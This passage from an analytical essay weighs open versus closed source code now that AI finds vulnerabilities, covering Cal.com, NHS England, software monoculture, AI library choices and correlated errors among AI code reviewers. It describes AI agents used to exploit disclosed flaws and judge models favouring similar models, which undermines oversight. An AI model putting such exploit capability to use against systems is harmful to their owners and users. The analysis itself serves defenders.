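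Individual cases from the autumn also favour attackers. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes one person who directed AI agents at print-management software four days after two flaws in it were disclosed. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports a developer's warning that even a rumour of a flaw can be enough for an AI agent to find it, which would undermine the practice of keeping flaws quiet until a patch is ready.

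The schools were vulnerable to flaws that had already become public. Mosk's data stop at the vendor's fix and don't show whether anyone installed it. Tenable (2026), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's annual report on breaches, describes a widening gap between disclosure and remediation. If customers take weeks to update, a vendor that finds and fixes twice as many flaws can leave them exposed to more publicly known ones.

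### A head start in tools

In Anderson's terms, Glasswing lowered λ for some defenders but not for attackers, so his cancellation didn't apply to the search itself. Mosk's study therefore doesn't test the effect of legibility, which helps anyone who can obtain the code. The data also contain no measure of how readable each firm's code was.

The disclosures come closer to a test, because both sides could read them. Defenders used the information to remove flaws, and over the first few months attackers didn't visibly make as much use of it. Information available to both sides can therefore help one side more, if the other lacks the capacity or incentive to use it. This is a weak reason to doubt that readable code must help attackers as much as it helps defenders, because there is little data on attacks after disclosure.

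The defenders' head start may also be temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. In a British government evaluation that Mosk cites, the leading Chinese models were only four to seven months behind American ones on cybersecurity tasks. The person who attacked the print-management software used a cheap model with openly available weights.

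## Organisations that hid their code, and those that refused to

An organisation can still try to keep its source code from attackers if they soon have models as strong as the defenders'. In spring 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com and NHS England, which oversees England's public health service, did this and gave AI as the reason. Discourse, which makes forum software, and the British government's own digital service argued publicly that hiding code was the wrong response.

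### Cal.com and Discourse

Cal.com published its source code for five years and stopped on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) gives security as the only reason. Finding a way into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI search public code systematically.

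Pumfleet also says in the post that each of the new AI security products finds different vulnerabilities, so nobody can be sure what is secure. If so, Cal.com's code may resemble Anderson's extreme case of a program with a million hard-to-find flaws, where easier searching helps attackers more than defenders. But Pumfleet gives no counts, and the scanners' results will also differ if many of their reports are false positives.

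Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy. The company says its commercial version has diverged a lot, with major rewrites of the login and data-handling code. Attackers can still read whatever the two versions share, so secrecy mainly protects the rewritten parts.

Both sides could cite what happened to Cal.com in January, when its code was still public. Underhill (2026), in *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings*, reports that researchers at Gecko Security had found permission mistakes that would let an attacker take over any account and see private bookings. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), the public record of a login flaw with the same effect, lists every version from 3.1.6 until the fix in 6.0.7 as affected. The flaw therefore survived several major versions in code anyone could read, but Cal.com did fix it, and the record showed no known exploitation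 in mid-January.

Discourse responded to Cal.com by saying it would stay open source. It argued that attackers can study a web application from the outside anyway, so closing the source mostly reduces the number of defenders who can see all of it. Its latest monthly release had fixed 50 security issues that the company found by running GPT-5.4 on its own code for several days at a time.

The scan works much like Mozilla's, but it covers hundreds of *controllers*, the parts of a web application that handle incoming requests. An AI agent has to demonstrate each suspected flaw with a test before a person looks at it, and it usually proposes a fix too. A full scan might cost $2,000 at list prices, or about $50 through a subsidised subscription. The year before, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on scans by outside firms.

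The 50 fixes are good evidence for AI scanning but hardly any evidence for open source, because Discourse's own team ran the scans. Cal.com could scan its private code in the same way for a similar price, and an attacker could scan Discourse's public code.

Open code lets outsiders help with security. Discourse says that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over the years, and that researchers do better work when they can read the source. It doesn't say how many recent flaws outsiders found. It has paused its cash rewards for reporting flaws, because AI has made them so easy to find that the company struggles to share out the money fairly.

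Discourse suspects that companies often close their code for business reasons, such as to stop competitors copying it, and then present the decision as a security measure. It offers no evidence that Cal.com did this. Cal.diy counts slightly against this theory, because its licence lets competitors reuse the code, though they don't get the rewritten parts.

Neither company compares attacks or break-ins under the two policies. Discourse says it has seen no evidence in 13 years that public code made it less secure, but it has never had a closed version to compare with. Pumfleet hopes to reopen the code one day but sets no date or condition.

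### NHS England and the government's reply

The NHS had published thousands of repositories, because British policy is to publish publicly funded code unless there is a good reason not to. On 29 April 2026 an internal guidance note, SDLC-8, reversed the default. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), all repositories had to be private from 11 May unless the organisation's Engineering Board approved an exception. Teams had a week to request one.

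HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, reported that the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to Claude Mythos, prompted the order by telling NHS England about vulnerabilities it had found in open-source software used by the NHS. The lab's director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that attackers who exploited these flaws could seriously affect public services, but that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". He also said the flaws weren't unique to the NHS. If they were in components that other people publish, attackers could still read those components after the NHS had closed its own repositories.

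The note warned that, besides individual flaws, public repositories reveal design decisions, configuration details and other context, which AI models can now piece together on a large scale. That worry is reasonable, since a model can read every repository an organisation has published, which few people would have the patience to do.

NHS England may also have struggled to maintain its code. A source quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* said the organisation didn't believe it had the capacity to maintain open-source software. If so, this is the best argument for closing the code, because publishing a repository mainly helps attackers when nobody is finding and fixing its flaws, although well-meaning outsiders may still report some.

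A pause could give an organisation time to work out what it has. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, called the order a "sensible temporary step" but expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article by Sal Kimmich and Simon John, criticises NHS England for acting without publishing a threat model.

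Other critics said there was little to protect. Eden (2026), in *NHS goes to war against open source*, says most of the repositories hold things like data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs. Eden was head of open technology at NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, which released the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could install it. Millions of people used the app, and by Eden's account the open code caused no security incidents. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about neglected repositories because people watched this app unusually closely.

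On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for digital work across government, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* with the science ministry. The service told departments to keep code open by default and not to use secrecy as a substitute for maintenance, though it didn't name NHS England.

The service conceded that publishing source code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that this effect may grow with AI, especially where maintenance is weak and repairs are slow. Its argument depends heavily on the effect being modest, but the guidance gives no measurement to support that. It cites unspecified user research for the claim that the main risk comes from weaknesses that organisations fail to fix quickly.

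Departments may still close code when publishing it would create a specific and credible route to harm. They have to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what the attacker would gain from the source, and how this would realistically lead to harm. They also have to renew the exception periodically. If nobody maintains a system, the service wants the department to staff it or shut it down, because making a repository private does not fix flaws in the running system.

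That is sound advice, but hiring people or retiring a system can take months. A short closure in the meantime seems defensible if the department sets an end date and does that work. NHS England called its closure temporary, but The Register's *NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* (2026) reports that NHS England gave no estimate of when the closure would end.

The Government Digital Service had warned that closure can become a "one-way door", because private code drifts and gets harder to publish again. So far NHS England fits that description. In mid-May, estimates of the number of closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. On 23 November, Näder (2026) reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that at least 152 more had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September. Across four NHS-related organisations,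 about a third of the repositories had disappeared since May.

Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code, but the missing repositories are easy to check. They include standards that let health systems exchange data, and code that produces health statistics. Other people need to read this material, and it is hard to see how most of it would help an attacker.

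The government's guidance has not changed this. OpenSSF explains that the Government Digital Service's standards apply across government but are enforced inconsistently, and NHS England has a lot of independence. NHS England may also cease to exist before it ends its temporary measure. Collis (2026), in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, describes a bill, before the House of Lords in October, that would abolish it.

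None of these accounts measures the effect on security. NHS England closed only some of its repositories, so flaws found, repair times and incidents could be compared between the closed and open ones. The comparison would be rough because NHS England didn't pick the closed ones at random.

### How much does secrecy still protect?

Opponents of both closures argue that AI can analyse software without its source code. Whether that matters depends on what outsiders can still get.

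Customers who run a program on their own devices have its machine code. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview was extremely good at reconstructing plausible source code from machine code. Anthropic's researchers used it this way to find vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave them full control of a smartphone. Vendors hadn't yet fixed any of these flaws, so Anthropic gave no details that outsiders could check. Anthropic also expected its Glasswing partners to use the model on compiled programs, according to an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

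There is less independent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in April that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself in controlled conditions. That supports the general worry about attackers, but it doesn't show how much worse the model would do without source code. FOSS Force (2026), in an article criticising Cal.com, repeats a software executive's story about a model that was given only the machine code of an Apple program from 1986. The model worked out what the programmer intended and found a subtle bug. However, a home computer program from 1986 is tiny compared with a modern browser.

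Without source code, models probably do worse at tasks that depend on knowing what the programmer intended. Compiling source code removes the comments and often the names. In the renaming experiments, the loss of names hurt descriptions of a program's purpose much more than detection of standard flaws, so keeping source code secret should hide permission mistakes better than memory errors.

Researchers could measure how much secrecy slows an attacker by compiling an open-source program and giving the same AI reviewer the source in one run and only the machine code in another, with equal budgets. Anthropic's account of its closed-source work includes no such comparison, so it is good evidence that secrecy can fail but does not show how long secrecy delays an attacker.

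Web services like Cal.com's are a different case, because the main program runs on the company's servers and outsiders never get its machine code. Discourse points out that users' browsers still receive a lot, including part of the code that checks what people type and descriptions of how to send requests to the server. But the permission checks that matter have to run on the server, which is where the invoice company's `download_invoice` would be.

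An attacker could find the invoice flaw without seeing any code, by requesting a stranger's invoice, but a flaw that appears only under an unusual combination of settings is much harder to find by trial and error. Probing a live service also leaves traces in its logs and can hit request limits, while nobody notices an attacker reading a downloaded repository. Secrecy probably protects a web service better than a browser or a phone, and the argument about machine code barely applies to Cal.com.

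A closed service can also hide its fixes, which attackers could otherwise study to find the flaw. Cal.com can update its own servers before anyone outside knows about it. Discourse says it can update the forums it hosts within hours, but a community that runs its own copy has to install the update itself.

Secrecy does much less for code that was public until recently. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) points out that taking code offline doesn't remove existing copies. Eden helped get every NHS repository backed up, and GitHub's *nhsx mirror* is a public collection of such copies. An old copy stays useful to attackers as long as its flaws remain in the running software. In the OpenBSD study, flaws often remained for years, although AI reviewers should find them faster. Secrecy therefore benefits new code at once but old code only as programmers repair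 or rewrite it, which makes Cal.com's rewrite of its login code an important part of its case.

Anderson's formula gives a rough way to weigh all this against the loss of outside help. Suppose that hiding the code makes an attacker's search take λ times as long. Suppose also that outsiders had been doing a share s of the defensive searching, and that they all stop. An attacker then needs longer than before only if

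λ × (1 − s) > 1

If secrecy makes attackers' search five times as long, closing the code helps unless outsiders were doing more than 80% of the defensive searching. If secrecy makes attackers' search only 25% longer, which might be what the government means by "modestly", the threshold falls to 20%. When attackers already have a copy, λ is close to 1 for the old code, and losing any outside help makes that code less safe.

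AI probably lowers both λ and s. Good models help attackers manage without the source, which reduces λ. A company can also run its own searches for a few thousand dollars, so it depends less on outsiders, which reduces s. Discourse emphasises the first change and overlooks the second, even though its own scans are a good example of it.

### Secret code can still be readable

An organisation can hide its code and still keep it easy to read, as Google's internal repository shows. A company can give its own staff and AI reviewers code with clear names and up-to-date comments, along with a threat model, while outsiders see only the running service.

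The table gives the time an attacker should expect to need. It uses the figures from the earlier worked example, in which defenders search for 10,000 hours and a search takes five times as long without legible source. For simplicity, it treats illegible source and machine code as equally hard to read.

| | Source stays secret | Source leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible source** | 50,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
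| **Illegible source** | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

After a leak, the legible program loses its advantage but is no worse off than the illegible one, because its defenders had already removed more flaws. This holds only under Anderson's ideal conditions, and only if the defenders searched for flaws. If a company comments its code well but never looks for flaws, a leak gives attackers a clear guide to the code. Leaving the source illegible is also risky, because an attacker's model may analyse it better than the company's engineers can.

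Keeping code secret does not stop insiders, because an employee with access can already read the repository, as can anyone who steals that employee's password. The Register quotes Eden's view that phishing, poor passwords and insiders are bigger risks than subtle mistakes in code. Legible code would help a dishonest employee find a weakness, but it would also help colleagues notice a suspicious change. It is more important to limit what each account can do and to keep passwords and keys out of the code. The Government Digital Service expects teams to keep them out of private repositories as well as public ones.

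Copies made before the closure are less of a problem for this plan, because they contain the old code but none of the comments, tests and threat models that the team writes afterwards. An organisation with private repositories can also be franker in its documentation, for example about which component it trusts least, but it should still assume that this text might leak.

Getting people to find and fix flaws is the harder problem. Discourse says that publishing its code pushes it to find flaws sooner, while the Government Digital Service warns that keeping a repository private can make repairs seem less urgent. If NHS England closed its code partly because it lacked the staff to maintain it, closing it won't fix the shortage. An organisation can run a simple check on its private code by giving the repository to a new employee or an AI reviewer and asking who is allowed to do what in the program.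 If they can't work it out from the code and its documentation, the code is too unclear for the organisation's own reviewers to check properly.

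## Shared libraries and shared reviewers: the case for diversity

An organisation that hides its own code still runs a lot of code written by other people. Log4j, for example, is a free library that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, that let attackers take control of many of the servers running it. The flaw had been there since 2013, in code that anyone could read. A huge range of products contained Log4j, often because another library depended on it, so many organisations first had to find out where they were running it.

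Log4j had the usual advantages of a familiar library, but one mistake in it exposed all those products at once.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known warning about this kind of risk. It concerned Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on most desktop computers. Schneier, who co-wrote it, later restated the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). If everyone uses the same program, one exploit can affect everyone, much as one disease ruined Ireland's potato crop in the 1840s because farmers had planted a single variety.

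Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, borrowed a formula from ecology to measure how bad a monoculture is:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of computers that run system i. Four equally popular systems give a D of 4, and a single universal system gives 1. In June 2013 Windows ran on 91.5% of desktop computers, so D was 1.39. The 500 fastest supercomputers had an even lower D, 1.27, and most of them ran a free operating system, so a monoculture can arise without a monopolist. D also depends on what counts as a different system. Counting every version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux separately raises the desktop figure to almost 4, although those versions share a lot of code.

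By 2010 Schneier thought the argument had three weaknesses. Computers that run the same program still differ in their settings, networks and other defences, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system that experts have secured is safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. Two or three alternatives also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and an attacker can pick the weakest.

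Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the conventional view "oversimplifies and misleads", because it ignores how attackers react. The reasoning appears in more detail in a workshop report for the US Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). The Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on every new desktop computer, and the workshop considered three kinds of attack:

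| | What the attacker exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| **Configuration attack** | A mistake in how someone set up the computer | Helps defenders, because experts can get one configuration right |
| **Technology attack** | A mistake in the software itself | Helps attackers, because every computer has the same flaw |
| **Trust attack** | One computer's misplaced trust in another | Can help defenders, because a mixed network is more likely to contain a weak computer that leads to the rest |

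The workshop's experts believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead, but expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once those mistakes were gone. To counter these attacks, they proposed *automated diversity*, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program, such as to where it keeps things in memory, without changing what the program does. An exploit that works on one copy will then probably only crash another.

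Randomising the memory layout makes the running copies differ but leaves the source code the same for every reader, which is good for legibility. But it works only some of the time, and it turns some break-ins into crashes, which helps little if the system has to stay running. It also does nothing about flaws that don't depend on the memory layout, such as Log4Shell and the invoice flaw. Every randomised copy of `download_invoice` would still give a stranger the file.

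### A calculation with two programs

Diversity can lower or raise the risk, depending on what an attacker has to break. Suppose a company uses two programs, and each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can exploit. In the "partly shared" column, if one program has such a flaw, there is a 50% chance that the other does too.

| | Identical programs | Partly shared flaws | Independent flaws |
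|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker must break both** | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| **Attacker needs only one** | 10% | 15% | 19% |

The first row would apply if two teams each wrote a permission check and both checks had to approve a download. If their flaws are independent, the second check cuts the risk by a factor of ten. If the flaws are partly shared, it only halves the risk, and a second copy of the same check doesn't reduce it at all. The second row would apply to a network in which breaking into any one computer opens up the others. Diversity increases the risk there because it gives the attacker two chances to break in.

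In an intermediate case, the company runs one program in half of its offices and the other program in the rest, and a break-in can't spread between the two groups. Whether it uses one program or both, it loses 10% of its offices on average. If the programs fail independently, using both lowers the chance of losing every office from 10% to 1%, but creates an 18% chance of losing half of them. That may be worthwhile for a government that fears everything failing at once, but each office's own risk is still 10%.

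### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

In the 1980s, engineers were already using *N-version programming* to make software more reliable. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions run side by side and vote on each answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and do so independently, a majority will fail on about three inputs in a million.

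*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

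Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed on the same test, and on two of those, eight did. If failures were independent, the expected number of tests with multiple failures would be about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by calculating an angle, but forgot one of the two values it could have. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with other people's. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They concluded that voting might be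 much less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. In the main test, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

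One mistake caused most of this. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the AI-written programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much bigger. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs had failures on exactly the same inputs.

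Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But more than half of the first figure comes from one program with 10,469 failures. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but did little to reduce failures from a mistake that many programs shared. The published totals are what you would get if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a single program has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a majority vote of three programs still gets those inputs wrong 31% of the time.

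AI has therefore made varied code much easier to produce, but it hasn't made the variants independent. *Galapagos* (2024), a tool that uses a language model to write alternative versions of existing functions, produced 234 variants of 30 programs and verified that they behaved the same. Such variants could disrupt an exploit that relies on low-level details. But a variant that behaves exactly like `download_invoice` would also let strangers download invoices.

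### When the alternative is worse

The two-program calculation assumed that both programs were equally good. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated what happens when they are not. In their simulation, an attacker breaks into some of a company's 2,003 computers and tries to spread to the rest.

In one test, the attacker ended up controlling 36.9% of the applications when every computer ran an operating system with a 20% chance of being vulnerable. That share rose to 45.1% when about half of the computers switched to a second system with a 40% chance. But adding a browser with a 20% chance of being vulnerable to a network that had used one with a 40% chance lowered the attacker's share from 40.8% to 38.9%.

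These results are less surprising than they sound. The simulated attacker already had an exploit for every flaw, so running two systems couldn't provide one of the main benefits of diversity, which is forcing the attacker to do extra work. Without that benefit, the result was mostly an average of a good product and a bad one. The researchers also chose the vulnerability rates, so the simulation shows that diversity can hurt but not how often it does.

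The study also defines the correlation between ten versions of a program as 1 − M/10, where M is the number of separate flaws in them that each need their own exploit. With ten separate flaws, the correlation is 0 and the attacker needs ten exploits. With one flaw common to all ten versions, the correlation is 0.9 and one exploit is enough, so paying for ten versions protects the company no better than paying for one.

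In a separate simulation, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) found that switching programs in response to a detected attack usually worked much better than switching on a schedule. Responding this way only helps a company that detects the attack and has a replacement ready.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman describe a study of 2,270 vulnerabilities, recorded over 18 years in 11 operating systems, which found large potential gains from running several different systems together. The study covered systems designed to keep working after a break-in, where an attacker has to defeat several machines at once. This matches the first row of the two-program table, where diversity is most useful.

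### One library or a thousand

Most companies have to choose between using a common library and writing their own code, not among ten versions of the same program. A common library can get far more review than any one company could afford, and a single fix helps everyone who uses it. But attackers can also use any flaw the reviewers miss against all of those users.

Suppose 1,000 companies each need a module that checks permissions. If they write their own, each has a chance r of suffering an attack through it in a given year. If they share one, there is a chance q that attackers find a serious flaw in it that year, and they then reach a share u of the companies before those companies update. On average, sharing is safer if

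q × u < r

Let r be 2%, so attackers hit about 20 of the companies with private modules every year. Let q be 3%, because a popular library attracts more attackers. If nobody updates in time, sharing is worse, with an average of 30 victims a year. If 60% of the companies update before attackers reach them, the average falls to 12. Better review could instead lower q to 1%, which would bring the average down to 10 even if nobody updated in time.

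Whether a shared library makes software safer depends mostly on the library's quality and the speed of updates, and popularity guarantees neither. Log4j was very widely used, but a small group of volunteers maintained it.

Averages also leave out how the damage is spread over time. With private modules, there are about 20 victims every year. With the shared library and no timely updates, most years have no victims, but occasionally all 1,000 companies are hit at once. A hospital system or an electricity network might reasonably accept a somewhat higher average to avoid everyone being hit together.

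AI affects all three numbers. It should raise r. Attackers used to ignore most small companies' private code because it wasn't worth a week of a skilled person's time, but an AI agent can test a thousand unfamiliar websites for mistakes like the invoice flaw, so being unusual offers less protection than it did. AI could lower q if defenders search popular libraries first. The Apache Software Foundation hosts Log4j, and a search like the foundation's August scan protects everyone who uses the code. But u may go up, since the person who attacked print-management software in the autumn of 2026 needed only four days after the flaws became public.

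AI agents don't yet seem to help much with updates. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that 2.46% of the library versions coding agents selected had flaws that were already public. They put the net security effect of the agents' library changes at −98, compared with +1,316 for human programmers. These totals partly reflect how many changes each group made, but the negative total means the agents' changes made security worse overall.

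On balance, this favours sharing well-reviewed libraries for code that is easy to get wrong, as long as somebody is responsible for updating them. It doesn't favour adopting a library just because it is common.

### Which libraries do AI models choose?

As AI writes more of the world's code, its choice of libraries could make software more uniform. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming any libraries. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, although thousands are in wide use.

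The reference solutions to the same tasks used only 34 libraries, so which libraries the models picked is better evidence of narrowness than how many they used. All eight models had the same top three: NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which people use for calculations, tables and charts. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks where the reference solution did not use it. When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. These are older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompt for the 525 tasks told them to use an external library.

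Agents that work on existing projects look much less uniform. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. They added a new library to a project's official list of dependencies in only 1.3% of the changes, so most of that variety probably came from choices people had already made.

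Use can also be concentrated in a few libraries even when the list is long. React, a library for building web pages, appeared in more than a third of the TypeScript and JavaScript changes that imported anything external. Human programmers also use React a great deal, and the study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether agents are narrowing the choice of libraries.

New projects are a better test, because there the agent makes the choice. Amplifying, a company that sells this kind of research to toolmakers, gave Claude Code requests such as "add caching" in four small sample projects. The first edition, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), found that the most common single answer was to use no outside product at all and write the feature from scratch. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which used data from June 2026, this tendency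 had grown stronger:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **All categories** | 11% | 21% |
| **Caching** | 0% | 57% |
| **Authentication (logging users in)** | 52% | 64% |
| **Forms and validation** | 18% | 48% |

The table gives the share of answers in which the model wrote its own code. When Fable chose a product instead, it sometimes chose the same one every time: Stripe for payments (21 of 21) and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release (55 of 55). Hernandez-Castro and Rossman's D is 1 in both categories, the lowest possible value.

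Some categories are small. Authentication had only 44 answers from Fable, and a sample project with no real users may not need a professional login service. The trend also comes from one company's models. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a broader, planned experiment that will check whether one library gets more than half of an agent's choices, and whether the favourite is the same across two tools and two languages.

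Code that a model writes from scratch may not prevent monoculture, even though each company gets its own. If 10,000 companies ask the same model for a login check, the results will differ in their details but could contain the same conceptual mistake, as the circle calculations did in Ron's experiment. Attackers would then have a common flaw to look for. Each company would have to find the mistake in its own code, because there would be no shared library for a maintainer to fix and no version number to look up.

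Separately generated modules with the same vulnerabilities would combine the worst features of sharing and not sharing. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. An easy test would be to ask several models for the same security feature a few hundred times and count which flaws recur. Until then, the amount of AI-written login code is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the code has the same flaws throughout.

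### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

AI reviewers can be too similar as well. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in a program, and their misses are independent, only 4% of the flaws get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the flaws the first one missed, 16% get past both, which is only slightly better than the 20% that one reviewer misses.

Two studies suggest that models' mistakes overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies.

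In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Neither study tested whether models can audit code for vulnerabilities, and the models of early 2025 are well behind today's. The experiment with the interceptor program is closer to the subject, and programs written by different companies' agents also had a mistake in common there. The circle error also shows why using one model as both programmer and reviewer is risky. A model that treats the circle through three points as always the smallest one around them may write the wrong calculation and then approve it. Running the program doesn't help if the model uses the same wrong idea to work out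 the expected answer.

Adding a different reviewer is usually safer than adding a different program. A weak operating system gives attackers another way in, as in Chen's simulation, but a weak reviewer leaves a strong reviewer's findings in place. The main drawback is false positives, which somebody has to check. Security companies have used this idea against malicious software for years. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a system that ran several antivirus products on each suspicious file. It detected 98% of 7,220 malicious programs and did better than a single product in 35% of cases.

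A maintainer therefore probably gains more from adding a second model from another company than from running the same one twice, though the difference may be smaller than the brand names suggest. A language model should share fewer blind spots with tools that work in a completely different way, such as Mozilla's automated fuzzing or a checker that proves simple properties, or with a person who knows what the software is for.

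### What duplicate reports suggest

In 2026, Linux kernel developers complained that different people were sending them the same bugs, which they had found with AI. In the early test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, about one in nine serious findings was a duplicate.

These reports waste maintainers' time. They also suggest that an attacker with similar tools will find the same flaws, which raises p in Rescorla's inequality.

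Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones. An AI search has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. Two people each run a search and report what they find, and then an attacker runs a third.

| | Expected number | Chance that the attacker finds each one |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws that both people reported** | 6.4 | 80% |
| **Flaws that only one person reported** | 5.0 | 52% |
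| **Flaws that nobody reported** | 88.6 | 1% |

Maintainers could therefore use duplicates to decide what to fix first. If three strangers report the same flaw within a week, others have probably found it too, even if all three were discreet, so keeping it quiet for months while preparing a perfect fix would be dangerous. A single report isn't very reassuring either, because in this example the attacker still has about an even chance of finding that flaw.

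The estimate depends on the searches being independent. Two people may report the same bug because they both read about a similar one the day before, or because they used the same commercial scanner with the same instructions. In that case, an attacker with a different tool might be less likely to find it. But attackers can read the same news and often buy the same tools, so the maintainer shouldn't count on this.

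Cal.com reported less overlap than the kernel developers did. It said that each AI security product it tried found different vulnerabilities, and gave this as a reason to close its code. Both accounts could be accurate. Tools with different instructions may search different parts of a program, and their false positives will also differ, while the kernel attracts so many searchers that some are bound to find the same things. Neither Cal.com nor the kernel developers have published a list of confirmed flaws showing which tools found each one, which would settle the question.

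Duplicates can also be good news, because they may mean that these tools have few flaws left to find. But they don't prove that the program is nearly clean. In the example, 88 or 89 of the original 100 flaws are still unreported, and a better model, or just a different one, might easily find many of them. A maintainer who starts to see mostly duplicates should quickly fix the flaws they report and then try another kind of reviewer.

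## Whether people can still check code that machines write

A person who knows what the software is for reviews code very differently from a language model, but only if people can still follow the code. In a footnote to *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla qualifies its argument that Firefox has a finite number of bugs, warning that as AI does more of the programming, code could "surpass human comprehension". Bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore calls human-comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems.

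If new AI reviewers search ten times as fast, but bugs in new code take ten times as much searching to find, defenders are no better off with the new code than they were with the old. Mozilla doesn't think this has happened to Firefox, because an elite human researcher could have found every bug the AI has found so far. But Firefox contains decades of code that people wrote, so the same may not hold for code that machines write.

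### Bun: a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Until May 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation took 11 days and used computing worth about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

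Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once over 11 days, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, one person could have read about 3.5% of them in that time.

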